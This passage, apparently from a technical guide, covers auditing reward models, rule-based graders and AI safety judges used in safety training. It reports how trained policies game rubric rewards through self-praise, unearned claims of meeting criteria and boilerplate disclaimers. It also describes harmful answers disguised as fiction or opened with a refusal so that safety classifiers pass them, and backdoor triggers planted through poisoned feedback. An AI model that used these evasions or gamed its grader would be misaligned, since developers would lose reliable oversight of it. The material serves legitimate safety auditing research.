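Any two responses differ in dozens of ways, so one ranking error rarely shows what the preference model is rewarding. People and language models can easily propose explanations, but most fail when tested. For *RewardExplainer*, researchers had GPT-4o read pairs of responses and name behaviours that seemed to have earned the higher score. They then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response, removed it from the higher-scoring one, and re-scored both. Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model. Smaller models trained on these results did better, but the best reached only 48%.

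The team should therefore test a suspected bias with edits on several pairs before naming it. It can also search for possible biases automatically. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used a language model to propose biases and refine the proposals over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured responses with made-up content and responses with redundant spacing, which few people would have thought to test for.

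ARGO, the method that Sodhi and colleagues used to extract written criteria from a preference model, searches for the set of criteria, or rubric, that minimises

average of KL(P_rm(A beats B) ‖ P_judge(A beats B, given the rubric))

P_rm is the preference model's probability that response A is better than response B, and P_judge is the same probability from a language model that follows the rubric. The KL divergence grows quickly when the judge is confidently wrong. If the preference model gives A an 80% chance, the loss is 0.09 when the judge gives it 60% and 0.53 when the judge gives it 30%.

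In each round, one language model writes candidate rubrics, and the judge applies them to a set of response pairs. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics that match the preference model, and the next prompt includes feedback on earlier attempts. For a preference model trained on the choices of ordinary users, the rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs. Rubrics fitted directly to the users' choices reached about 64%, probably because the preference model smooths out some of the noise in those choices.

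The ordinary users' rubric rewarded concrete output, such as code or lists of steps, even when it contained minor inaccuracies. It also rewarded a confident tone that confirmed the user's view. A second preference model, trained on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies, produced a rubric that included a category for refusing unsafe requests and rewarded refusals under 60 words. This second model might well favour a brief refusal when a request is disguised. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so the differences between the rubrics cannot be attributed to taste alone.

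In a separate test on web pages, the rubric gave content and visual design more weight than whether the page worked. One page won for its better layout even though some of its buttons were broken. A dangerous answer could win similarly if the reward model gives presentation more weight than harm.

For a safety audit, ARGO's main limitation is that it produces one rubric for a whole domain. If disguised requests make up 0.5% of the pairs, a rubric that gets every one of them wrong loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. The team should therefore fit a separate rubric to pairs that resemble its failure transcripts. Sodhi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether removing an unwanted criterion from a rubric and training with the edited version would reliably improve the policy.

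All these methods need examples, and a red team may have found only a few. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, use the reward model to generate more. To get harmful responses that score too highly, they start with a language model trained on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write the response people would reject. At each step, this model proposes its k most likely next tokens, and the method picks the token that maximises

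r(x, text so far + token) + α · log(probability of the token)

The first term steers the text towards a high score, the second keeps it readable, and α sets the balance between them. Scoring unfinished text is an approximation, because the reward model was trained on complete responses. The finished response counts as a failure if it is still clearly bad but outscores the good response in the original pair. The researchers look for good responses that score too low by starting from a normally trained model and steering it towards low scores.

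The tests used HH-RLHF and another safety dataset, PKU BeaverTails, with reward models built on Mistral 7B. Guided generation was clearly better than random changes or prompts about chosen attributes at finding good responses that scored too low. For bad responses that scored too high, which matter most in a safety audit, it did only about as well as those simpler methods. A team might reasonably try the simpler methods first, since guided generation needs a model trained to write harmful text and a controlled place to run it.

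Pathmanathan and Huang then retrained the reward models with corrected examples based on 5% of the original data. The new reward models were more robust on average to padded responses, repeated harmful phrases and misspelt harmful words, but slightly less robust to harmful words in capitals. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. These reward models were weak to begin with, so failures may be harder to find in a stronger one. The method also doesn't show why the failures happen, so the team would still need to look for a shared feature and test it with edits.

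## Rule-based graders: tracing a wrong score to a rule

A preference model outputs a single number, so the team has to edit responses and score them again to explain a ranking error. A rule-based grader builds its score from many small judgments that the team can read individually. The best-documented example is OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, which Mu and colleagues described in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used them in safety training since the launch of GPT-4. The method is old, but later rewards use much the same arithmetic.

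### From yes-or-no answers to a reward

Scoring starts with an automated classifier that puts each prompt in a category, which determines the right type of response. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for subjects such as self-harm, also acknowledges the user's feelings. The model should comply with harmless requests.

A grader model then checks the response against 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "complies with at least part of the request". Fifteen of them count for hard refusals. The grader gets instructions and a few examples for each proposition and may answer only "yes" or "no". The reward uses the probability of "yes", so a doubtful case might count as 0.6.

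These probabilities also feed into five class scores, such as "ideal" and "disallowed content". The code multiplies the probabilities of the propositions that define each class, then rescales the five results to add up to one. The total reward is

R_total = R_preference + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

R_preference comes from a preference model trained only on helpfulness. Each φᵢ is one of the proposition or class probabilities, and wᵢ is its weight.

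Mu and colleagues fitted the weights with a hinge loss, computed on pairs of responses where one is better under the written policy. The loss is zero if the better response's total reward is at least 1 point higher. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the better response's lead, so a lead of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.6, and trailing by 0.5 gives a loss of 1.5. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights per response type.

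This loss doesn't favour a lead of more than 1 point, so the fitted weights tend to be no stronger than necessary. OpenAI wanted this so that the preference model could still influence things like writing style. But a safe response may then lead by little more than a point, and one bad judgment can erase that lead.

### Testing the reward before training

Mu and colleagues checked the total reward before any reinforcement learning. For each prompt that called for a hard refusal, they generated one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with disallowed content. They subtracted the ideal refusal's score from the other three and plotted the results as histograms. The helpfulness-only preference model did not separate the three classes. With the rules added, ideal refusals scored higher than flawed ones, and flawed ones scored higher than disallowed content.

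They also calculated an error rate, the share of comparisons in which another response scored higher than the ideal one. Adding the rules greatly reduced this rate for all three response types. The table shows the combined reward's error rate for each grader size. The three smaller graders used roughly 0.001%, 0.1% and 0.5% of the largest one's training compute.

| Grader | Accuracy on propositions | Errors, hard refusal | Errors, soft refusal | Errors, comply |
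|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

A weak grader did the most damage on requests that the model should answer. Likewise, safety in the training runs stayed about the same with smaller graders, but needless refusals increased.

A grader can have high average accuracy while barely distinguishing one response from another. On the proposition about disallowed content, the extra-small grader was right 7.4% of the time and the small one 92.5%. These figures add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if one grader nearly always answered yes and the other nearly always answered no. In that case, only about 7% of the test responses contained disallowed content, and the large grader could have missed as many as four in ten of those and still been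 right 96.9% of the time. A team should therefore measure how many harmful responses its grader catches, preferably on real failure transcripts.

The low error rates in the table leave out comparisons between flawed refusals and disallowed content, so a reward could score a harmful answer above every judgmental refusal and still have an error rate of zero. Mu and colleagues also used the rules, along with other filters, to check that each generated response had the intended traits, and resampled those that didn't. A harmful response that the grader failed to recognise would therefore probably never have reached the test, yet red-teamers look for such responses. In the human evaluation after training, 2.7% of the model's responses were still unsafe.

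### Splitting a wrong score into its parts

Because the total is a sum, the score gap is a sum as well:

score gap = [R_preference(safe) − R_preference(harmful)] + Σ wᵢ · [φᵢ(safe) − φᵢ(harmful)]

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy gives a harmful answer to a request that it should have refused. The preference model scores the harmful answer at 2.1 and a good refusal at 0.4. The refusal's rule terms add 0.95, for a total of 1.35. For simplicity, only one proposition, "complies" (weight −2.5), affects the harmful answer's score.

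If the grader gives a probability of 0.9 that the answer complies, the rule subtracts 2.25 and the total is −0.15. The refusal scores 1.5 higher. If the policy presents the same dangerous details as dialogue in a story and the probability falls to 0.1, the rule subtracts only 0.25. The total rises to 1.85, and the harmful answer scores 0.5 higher than the refusal. With these numbers, the harmful answer outscores the refusal when the probability is below 0.3.

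A misjudged proposition is one of four faults that can cause a ranking error here. In the fourth row of the table, the classifier has labeled the request harmless, so "complies" has a weight of +1 and the rule terms subtract 1.2 from the refusal's score.

| Situation | Rule terms, harmful answer | Total, harmful answer | Total, refusal | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | −2.25 | −0.15 | 1.35 | +1.50 |
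| "Complies" misjudged | −0.25 | 1.85 | 1.35 | −0.50 |
| No rule covers the harm | 0 | 2.10 | 1.35 | −0.75 |
| Wrong request category | +0.90 | 3.00 | −0.80 | −3.80 |
| Weight of −0.5 instead of −2.5 | −0.45 | 1.65 | 1.35 | −0.30 |

The team can tell these faults apart by changing one part at a time and recalculating. First, people label the propositions, and the team replaces the grader's probabilities with those labels, as 0 or 1. If "complies" becomes 1 in the story example, the harmful total falls to −0.40 and the refusal scores higher again, so the fault was in the grader's judgment.

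The class scores also need recalculating, because one misjudged proposition can affect several terms. Suppose a harmful answer opens with an apology, and the grader gives it 0.8 for "refuses" and 0.1 for "judgmental". If "ideal" means refusing without judging or complying, then with "complies" at 0.9, the product for "ideal" before rescaling is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.07. If the grader wrongly puts "complies" at 0.1, the product rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65. The answer then avoids a penalty and also gets much of the bonus for an ideal refusal.

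One repair is to write grader instructions that account for disguised harmful content. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a safety grader that scores practical help towards a harmful goal. Working code and usable instructions count as harmful even with a disclaimer or a fictional frame, while a refusal that only names the forbidden topic counts as safe. The grader also writes a sentence naming the rule it applied. Auditors can start from that rule, though it may not be the real reason for the score. The researchers checked the rules on 820 labelled pairs, but another language model supplied the labels, so the check could miss mistakes that both models make.

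If correct labels don't fix the ranking, the team should check the request category next. In Mu and colleagues' data, people agreed with 85% of the automatic "comply" labels, compared with 90% for hard refusals and 96% for soft refusals. If the 85% rate held throughout the training set, people would dispute the label on about 430 of its 2,855 "comply" prompts. For many of these, the reward may have favoured answering a request that called for a refusal.

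In the simple reward for AI agents that *RUBAS* (2026) uses as a baseline, a request's category can completely reverse the score. The agent earns reward on a harmful request only if it refuses and calls no tools, and on a benign request only if it calls a tool. If a harmful request is mislabelled as benign, the agent therefore gets zero for correctly refusing. The safe-completion reward from Yuan and colleagues largely avoids this, but its two component scores give the team less to trace.

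When the labels and category are right, reviewers can write down why the response is harmful and look for a proposition that covers that reason. If they find one, its weight may be too small; otherwise, the rules have a gap. Mu and colleagues tried setting weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, and the resulting policy used the ideal refusal style only 2.9% of the time. Multiplying the weights by ten raised this to 67.5%. But hand-set weights generally caused more over-refusal than fitted ones, so control pairs are essential when changing a weight.

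A single fitted weight can mislead because propositions such as "complies" and "disallowed content" are often true together, and the fit may split a penalty between them almost arbitrarily. Adding up the contributions of related propositions is safer than attributing a wrong score to one of them right away. The preference score remains a single unexplained number, although the rubric method from Sodhi and colleagues can roughly account for it.

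### How policies exploit rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applies the same idea more broadly. Each prompt has its own weighted list of criteria, and the reward reflects how well the response meets them. Later studies of policies trained against such lists for a long time suggest that a check before training, like the one by Mu and colleagues, isn't enough.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the grader had newly credited. With the weak grader, the share of new credits on medical questions that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A fixed grader can therefore become less accurate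 during training, because the policy learns to write what the grader wrongly accepts. The team should measure the grader's accuracy again on outputs from the period when the failure appeared.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The grader gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the response met only some of the parts, gave credit for something the response only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. With a safety rule such as "refuses and gives no usable details", the first kind of mistake could give full credit to a response that refuses and then provides the details. Splitting the rule into two propositions makes this mistake easier to catch.

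*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a cruder trick, in which a policy's answers increasingly included claims that they met the rubric, even when the required explanation was missing. By step 600 of one run, all eight responses earned full rubric credit on 41.2% of prompts, so the scores on those prompts no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones. The researchers regraded responses with a grader that had to quote supporting text for each criterion. Auditors can do the same with a failure transcript. If a criterion loses its credit under this grader, the original credit was probably a mistake.

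Better grading doesn't help when a rule is missing. After training with the strong grader on medical questions, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the balance of the criteria caused this, since about 90% of the rubric weight was for things to include and 9% for things to get right or avoid. They haven't shown this experimentally, for example by changing the weights and training again.

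A rubric like that could be dangerous when a harmful request is disguised. Some criteria reward safety advice, such as telling the user to see a doctor, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy these with boilerplate disclaimers. A hypothetical rubric might give 9 of its 10 points for technical content and a safety warning, and 1 for leaving out dangerous details. A full harmful answer with a warning would then score 0.9 and a plain refusal 0.1, even though the grader judged every criterion correctly.

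Policies don't exploit every fault in a reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for an irrelevant feature to a rubric reward, using one feature per run. The policy learned to exploit it in six of eight runs. In one set of runs, the policy began exploiting a bonus for certain words at about step 116 and one for praising its own answer at about step 478. Early in training, answers with the favoured words were slightly more likely than others to be good, while the odds for self-praising answers were about half as high. The policy seems to find a fault sooner when the rewarded feature tends to appear in good answers. That may make a bonus for technical detail more urgent to fix than a bonus for an odd phrase.

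*RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing rubrics before reinforcement learning, since most existing defences act only during training. Rules are well suited to early repair. Mu and colleagues note that an improved grading prompt applies immediately to every response, while a change to human labelling instructions may require discarding comparisons and collecting new ones. After repairing a rule, the team can re-score the original failure transcripts and the control pairs before starting a new training run.

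## AI judges and safety classifiers used as rewards

An AI judge answers one broad question about a response, and its answer becomes the reward, whereas a rule-based grader combines a model's answers to many small questions. The judge's answer is meaningful by itself, unlike a preference model's score, so re-scoring a failure transcript is informative even without a safe response to compare it with. For example, a judge that gives a plainly harmful response a 2% probability of harm is wrong.

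Unlike a saved preference model, a judge can return different verdicts on the same request. Many judges also run on a vendor's servers, where the vendor can replace them.

### From a verdict to a reward

Training code often reads the probabilities that the judge assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, and divides the "Yes" probability by their sum. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) also rescales the result with two constants fitted on samples from before training. The reward can then be the resulting probability or a yes-or-no verdict made by comparing that probability with a threshold.

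The team has to recover the threshold used in training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". At the usual threshold of 0.5, one judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, so they also tried much stricter thresholds. In one setting, an answer earned reward only if the judge gave it more than a 98% chance of being correct. The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, so the answer earned nothing, but re-scoring it at 0.5 would show full reward.

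The pairwise test can also miss a judge's mistake when the reward is yes-or-no. Suppose a judge gives a harmful response a 5% probability of harm and a refusal 1%. If the reward is one minus the probability, they earn 0.95 and 0.99, so the refusal still scores higher even though the judge missed the harm. With a yes-or-no reward and a threshold of 0.5, both earn 1. The score gap is zero, which isn't a ranking error, but the reward doesn't favor the refusal during training. The team should therefore report both the score gap and whether the judge missed the harm.

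Most of these studies used GRPO for training, which scales rewards by their spread within each prompt's group of responses, so a gap of 0.04 can have as much effect as a gap of 1. If one harmful response earns 0.95 and seven refusals earn 0.99, the harmful one is about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, just as it would be if it had earned 0 and the refusals 1.

### Verdicts that change

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once over five runs on a set of graded chemistry answers. In a smaller check on other material, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on 71 of 82 verdicts. Repeated sampling deals with this noise but doesn't show how much a verdict depends on wording.

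In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges translated and paraphrased versions of the same responses. Across six languages, Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts matched about 94% of the time for violence, crime and similar topics, but only 80% for automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Command-A's verdicts matched 98.7% of the time on that second group, but mostly because it gave nearly every response the same verdict. Its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect. The study has no human labels, so it doesn't show which verdicts are right. In an audit, scoring a few paraphrases of the transcript will show whether its verdict changes with the wording.

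A new version of a judge can differ from the old one in more than average strictness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific critique of each.

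In an audit, if every score rises by the same amount, the gaps stay the same. If the judge reorders responses, a gap can change sign, and if nearly all scores become equal, most gaps disappear. To find out which of these has happened, Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before switching versions.

A team also can't assume that newer judges are stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five version changes in essay scoring and found that strictness didn't shift in a consistent direction. It also warns that a hosted model's name can refer to different systems over time. The team should therefore log the judge's exact version and raw output with every reward during training.

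### Testing a judge before training

Lee and colleagues offer the most direct published test of AI judges as safety rewards. Their protocol has four stages:

1. Before training, fix the judge's question and a confidence threshold.
2. Offline, score human-labelled responses to see what kinds of mistakes the judge makes.
3. During training, track how much harm the judge misses.
4. Have people label a sample of the outputs from late in training.

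The only pass criterion they fixed in advance was the rule for choosing the threshold. They derived the others from the same case study, so nobody has yet tested those criteria on a new one.

If p is the judge's probability that a response is harmful, its confidence is

c = max(p, 1 − p)

A probability of 0.02 and one of 0.98 both give a confidence of 0.98. Developers can accept verdicts whose confidence meets a threshold and send the rest to a stronger, more expensive "delegate" judge. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 human-labelled examples.

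A confident miss is a harmful response that the judge labels safe with confidence at or above the threshold. Here, the judge assigns such a response at most about a 7% probability of harm. The response earns a reward of at least about 0.93 and never reaches the delegate.

In the offline test, Jev confidently missed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 16%). It never confidently flagged a harmless response. Lee and colleagues compared Jev with two open safety classifiers, setting each threshold so that all three delegated the same share of responses.

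| Judge | Confident misses | Confident false alarms | Misses shared with Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30 | 0 | |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 29 | 4 | 15 |
| WildGuard-7B | 33 | 1 | 16 |

If the judges' mistakes were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would share only about 3 of Jev's misses. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced Jev's confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but Jev would have delegated 63% of all responses.

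The researchers also edited harmful responses by adding sentences that offered an opinion, appealed to authority or claimed the response was safe. Across 801 tests, each kind of sentence changed at most 1.7% of the harmful verdicts, and none of the confident ones. Jev's question includes an instruction to ignore a response's claims about its own safety, which may have helped.

Re-scoring all 4,324 offline items with the vendor's new version of Jev cost $0.14. The new version had 29 confident misses instead of 30 and still no confident false alarms. The two versions gave the same verdict on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. Individual verdicts can change even when the totals are similar, so a team should also compare the versions on its own failure transcripts.

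The old threshold still met the 95% rule, so Lee and colleagues kept it. Choosing a new one would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two calibration examples. Their protocol requires repeating the offline tests and the training test after a version update, and all four stages after switching to a different judge. This update was mild, but Zhang and Yang's results show that others may not be.

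### Refusal wording that hides harm

The extra sentences in that test did not include refusals, which can mislead safety classifiers much more. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted a short refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", into harmful responses and left everything else unchanged. As a control, they inserted unrelated sentences, such as one about the capital of France.

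The table shows the share of 282 harmful responses that each classifier caught at first but passed after at least one of three sentences was added at the start.

| Classifier | Refusal added | Control sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
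| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had caught only 67.4% of the harmful responses to begin with, so a refusal reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The likely reason is its training data, which has 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. A classifier can do well on such data by treating refusal wording as proof of safety. The two Nemotron classifiers learned from data with a wider range of safe responses, and refusals affected them little more than control sentences did. But the classifiers differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove the cause.

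Feng and colleagues used fixed sentences on benchmark responses and did not train a policy or test Jev, but their check is easy to copy. If the harmful response in a pair contains a refusal or an apology, the team can delete it and score the rest. If the probability of harm rises from, for example, 4% to 70%, the deleted wording was probably hiding the harm. The team can also replace the refusal with a neutral sentence to check that the change in length isn't responsible.

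### The share and the amount of missed harm

Offline tests show which harmful responses a judge misses, but not whether training will make them more common. Lee and colleagues therefore measured misses in two ways as they trained their policies:

share = confident misses / all harmful responses

amount = confident misses / all responses to harmful prompts

They needed another way to decide which responses were harmful, so they used two models that had no part in the reward, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b. They compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299.

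The table shows four runs with Llama-3.1-8B, using Qwen3Guard's labels. The runs differ in random seed or form of reward. The middle columns give counts per 1,000 responses to harmful prompts.

| Reward from Jev | Harmful responses | Confident misses (amount) | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 103 → 30 | 14.8 → 5.4 | 14% → 18% |
| Probability, run 2 | 139 → 40 | 17.4 → 13.0 | 13% → 32% |
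| Yes or no, run 1 | 171 → 165 | 24.1 → 39.3 | 14% → 24% |
| Yes or no, run 2 | 195 → 124 | 20.0 → 37.4 | 10% → 30% |

The share rose in all four runs, but with the probability reward the amount fell. Training removed the harm that Jev caught faster than the harm it missed, so less harm remained, but Jev missed a larger share of it. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. The share alone would suggest instead that every policy had learned to exploit the judge. The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability, and the fall was statistically significant in seven.

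With the yes-or-no reward, the share of responses that were harmful but passed by the judge rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, both significant increases. Lee and colleagues call the policy's shift towards such responses "escape". In the second run, missed harm nearly doubled while total harm fell by about a third. Attack success on HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% in both runs, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have approved this reward.

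The probability reward probably did better because it still gives different scores to a response with a 5% probability of harm and one with 1%. With the yes-or-no reward, all eight responses earned the same score in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, so the model had nothing to learn from those groups. With probabilities, this happened in 70–75% of groups. But the yes-or-no version of Jev was tested only on Llama. When gpt-4o-mini supplied yes-or-no verdicts instead, the amount rose on Llama and fell on Qwen, but neither change was significant.

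Concentration makes failure transcripts easy to misread. By the end of the second probability run, about a third of the remaining harmful responses were confident misses. A red team that collected and re-scored failures at that point could conclude that training on the reward had led the policy to write confident misses, even though they had become less common during training. To check whether it had, the team needs outputs from early in training as well as the latest failures.

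The results were less reassuring when WildGuard was the reward. Missed harm, as judged by gpt-oss-120b, rose in both runs, and the rise in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, was significant. Most of the responses behind this increase began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Feng and colleagues had found that WildGuard is weak on such responses. Qwen3Guard showed no increase, but it labelled only 18 of 310 responses of this kind unsafe. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend tracking harm with two reference judges.

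In mathematics, where researchers can check the answers, training against a judge often makes the judge's errors much more common. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a small model on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Wang found that more accurate judges accepted a smaller share of wrong answers. After training against a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, a small policy got 99% of its wrong answers accepted, compared with 47% for a judge with 7 billion. Training may give a safety policy less incentive to exploit its judge's errors, because the policy can earn full reward by refusing, while a weak maths model can't reliably produce correct answers.

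The kind of error also matters. Yue and Vance found that when a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the trained model mostly repeated the mistake only on that question, but errors about a whole category spread much further. In one experiment, they varied the grader's verdicts on correct answers to 12 of the 750 training questions, all about the capitals of former states. The model declined to answer 5% of new questions of this kind that it had known before when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them all. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem. This experiment tested correct facts that the grader rejected, and an attempt to repeat the work on refusals was inconclusive, so the result may not hold for harmful answers that a judge accepts. A team should still check whether its judge's misses fall into one category.

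### What people found, and why a second judge settles little

Qwen3Guard makes mistakes too, so Lee and colleagues asked two people to label 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two probability-reward runs. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of these (interval 5.0% to 23.3%). Counting Qwen3Guard's flags as real misses by Jev would therefore have overstated the problem seven- to ninefold.

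The human labels are also uncertain. The two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When they disagreed, the final label usually followed one designated annotator. At least one annotator chose "harmful" for 33.3% of the flagged passes, but both annotators never chose it for the same confident miss. Some of these responses may be harmful in ways that are hard to see, and others may be borderline.

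Across the whole audit, Jev confidently passed 10 responses that the final label marked as harmful. As the delegate, gpt-4o-mini caught none of them. The stronger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one, the same response. The cases are too few and the labels too disputed to establish how often strong judges miss real harm, but these results show that asking a stronger judge may not resolve a disagreement between Jev and a person.

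Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern in ordinary grading of essays, dialogues and answers to questions. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets and had three language models judge the same items. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same vendors repeated it 94.8% of the time. The human raters had disagreed with one another on many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion.

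Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that Jev is right about a disputed response, and a second judge then agrees with Jev. If the second judge would agree 96% of the time when Jev is wrong and 98% of the time when Jev is right (the 98% is invented), the chance that Jev is right rises only to about 50.5%.

Adding more judges doesn't reliably help. Zhou accepted an answer only if three judges from different model families all did, but this still let through 55% of the trained model's wrong answers. In Yue and Vance's study, a majority vote of five judges had nearly the same blind spot as a single judge. Zhou cut wrongly accepted answers from 71.9% to 1.2% by making the judge work out its own answer before assessing the one it was shown. That works for arithmetic, but a safety question rarely has one correct answer to compare with.

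Red-team transcripts may be especially hard for judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges can fall to near-chance performance when the attacks, models or types of harm differ from those used to validate them. A second judge can help the team choose which pairs people should read first, but it can't replace human labels.

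## Substitutes when the training reward is unavailable

Few people outside the company that trained a model have its training reward. Companies that publish a model's weights seldom publish the reward models and written rules used in training, or the code that combined them, and companies that sell access to a closed model publish even less. Developers who build on another company's model therefore usually have no more access to the reward than academic researchers do. Both groups can try to infer a reward from how training changed the policy, or score their pairs with public reward models.

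### Inferring a reward from the policy

The closed-form solution for the trained policy, given earlier, can be rearranged to give the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term cancels when the team compares two responses to the same prompt, which leaves log(π / π_ref), known as the implicit reward. It is positive if training made the response more likely and negative if training made it less likely. To compute it, the team runs the response through both models, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each, and subtracts the reference model's total from the trained model's.

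Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, turned this into a measure called ReGap:

ReGap = log(π(safe) / π_ref(safe)) − log(π(harmful) / π_ref(harmful))

Xie and colleagues leave β out of ReGap because outsiders rarely know it and it changes only the scale, not the sign. If training had reached the exact solution, ReGap would equal the score gap divided by β. They treat a ReGap close to or below zero on a prompt as an indication that the reward is wrong for that prompt.

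The table shows three invented cases in which only two responses are possible. The first two are the earlier examples with β at 0.1.

| Effect of training | Harmful response before | Harmful response after | ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made harm more likely | 1% | 36% | −4.0 |
| Made harm less likely, but not by enough | 99% | 64% | +4.0 |
| Changed little | 60% | 58% | +0.1 |

Multiplying the first two values by β recovers the original score gaps of −0.4 and +0.4. The policy in the second row gives the harmful response most often, but its ReGap is strongly positive because ReGap measures how training changed the policy, not how the policy behaves now.

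A real model can show the same split. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small model on pairs of valid and invalid routes through a graph. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model never produced a valid route. A positive ReGap therefore doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

### A test on planted backdoors

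Xie and colleagues tested ReGap on models known to have a backdoor, a secret string, or trigger, that makes an otherwise safe model comply with harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, showed how to plant one by adding the trigger to some prompts in the human comparisons and marking the harmful response as the better one. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, then released five backdoored models built on Llama-2-7B, each with its own trigger. They poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong.

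For each test prompt, Xie and colleagues treated the model's response without the trigger as the safe response and its response with the trigger as the harmful one. They computed ReGap for this pair with different strings added to the prompt, using the original Llama-2-7B as the reference model. ReGap was negative on about 20% of prompts when no trigger was added, about 40% with the other models' triggers, and nearly 99% with the true trigger.

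The 99% figure is weak evidence because a negative ReGap was close to guaranteed. The harmful responses came from the same model with the same trigger, so that model was bound to assign them high probability, while the reference model had never learned to respond to the trigger.

The 20% is more informative because on those prompts the policy had just written the safe response. Suppose a policy fails on 5% of a team's prompts, and ReGap is negative on 99% of those and 20% of the rest. Only about one in five prompts with a negative ReGap would then be real failures. But some of the 40% may reflect real weaknesses. Rando and colleagues found that random strings lowered the average safety score of all five models, in one case from 2.78 to −0.50.

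### The fault could be in the reward or in the learning

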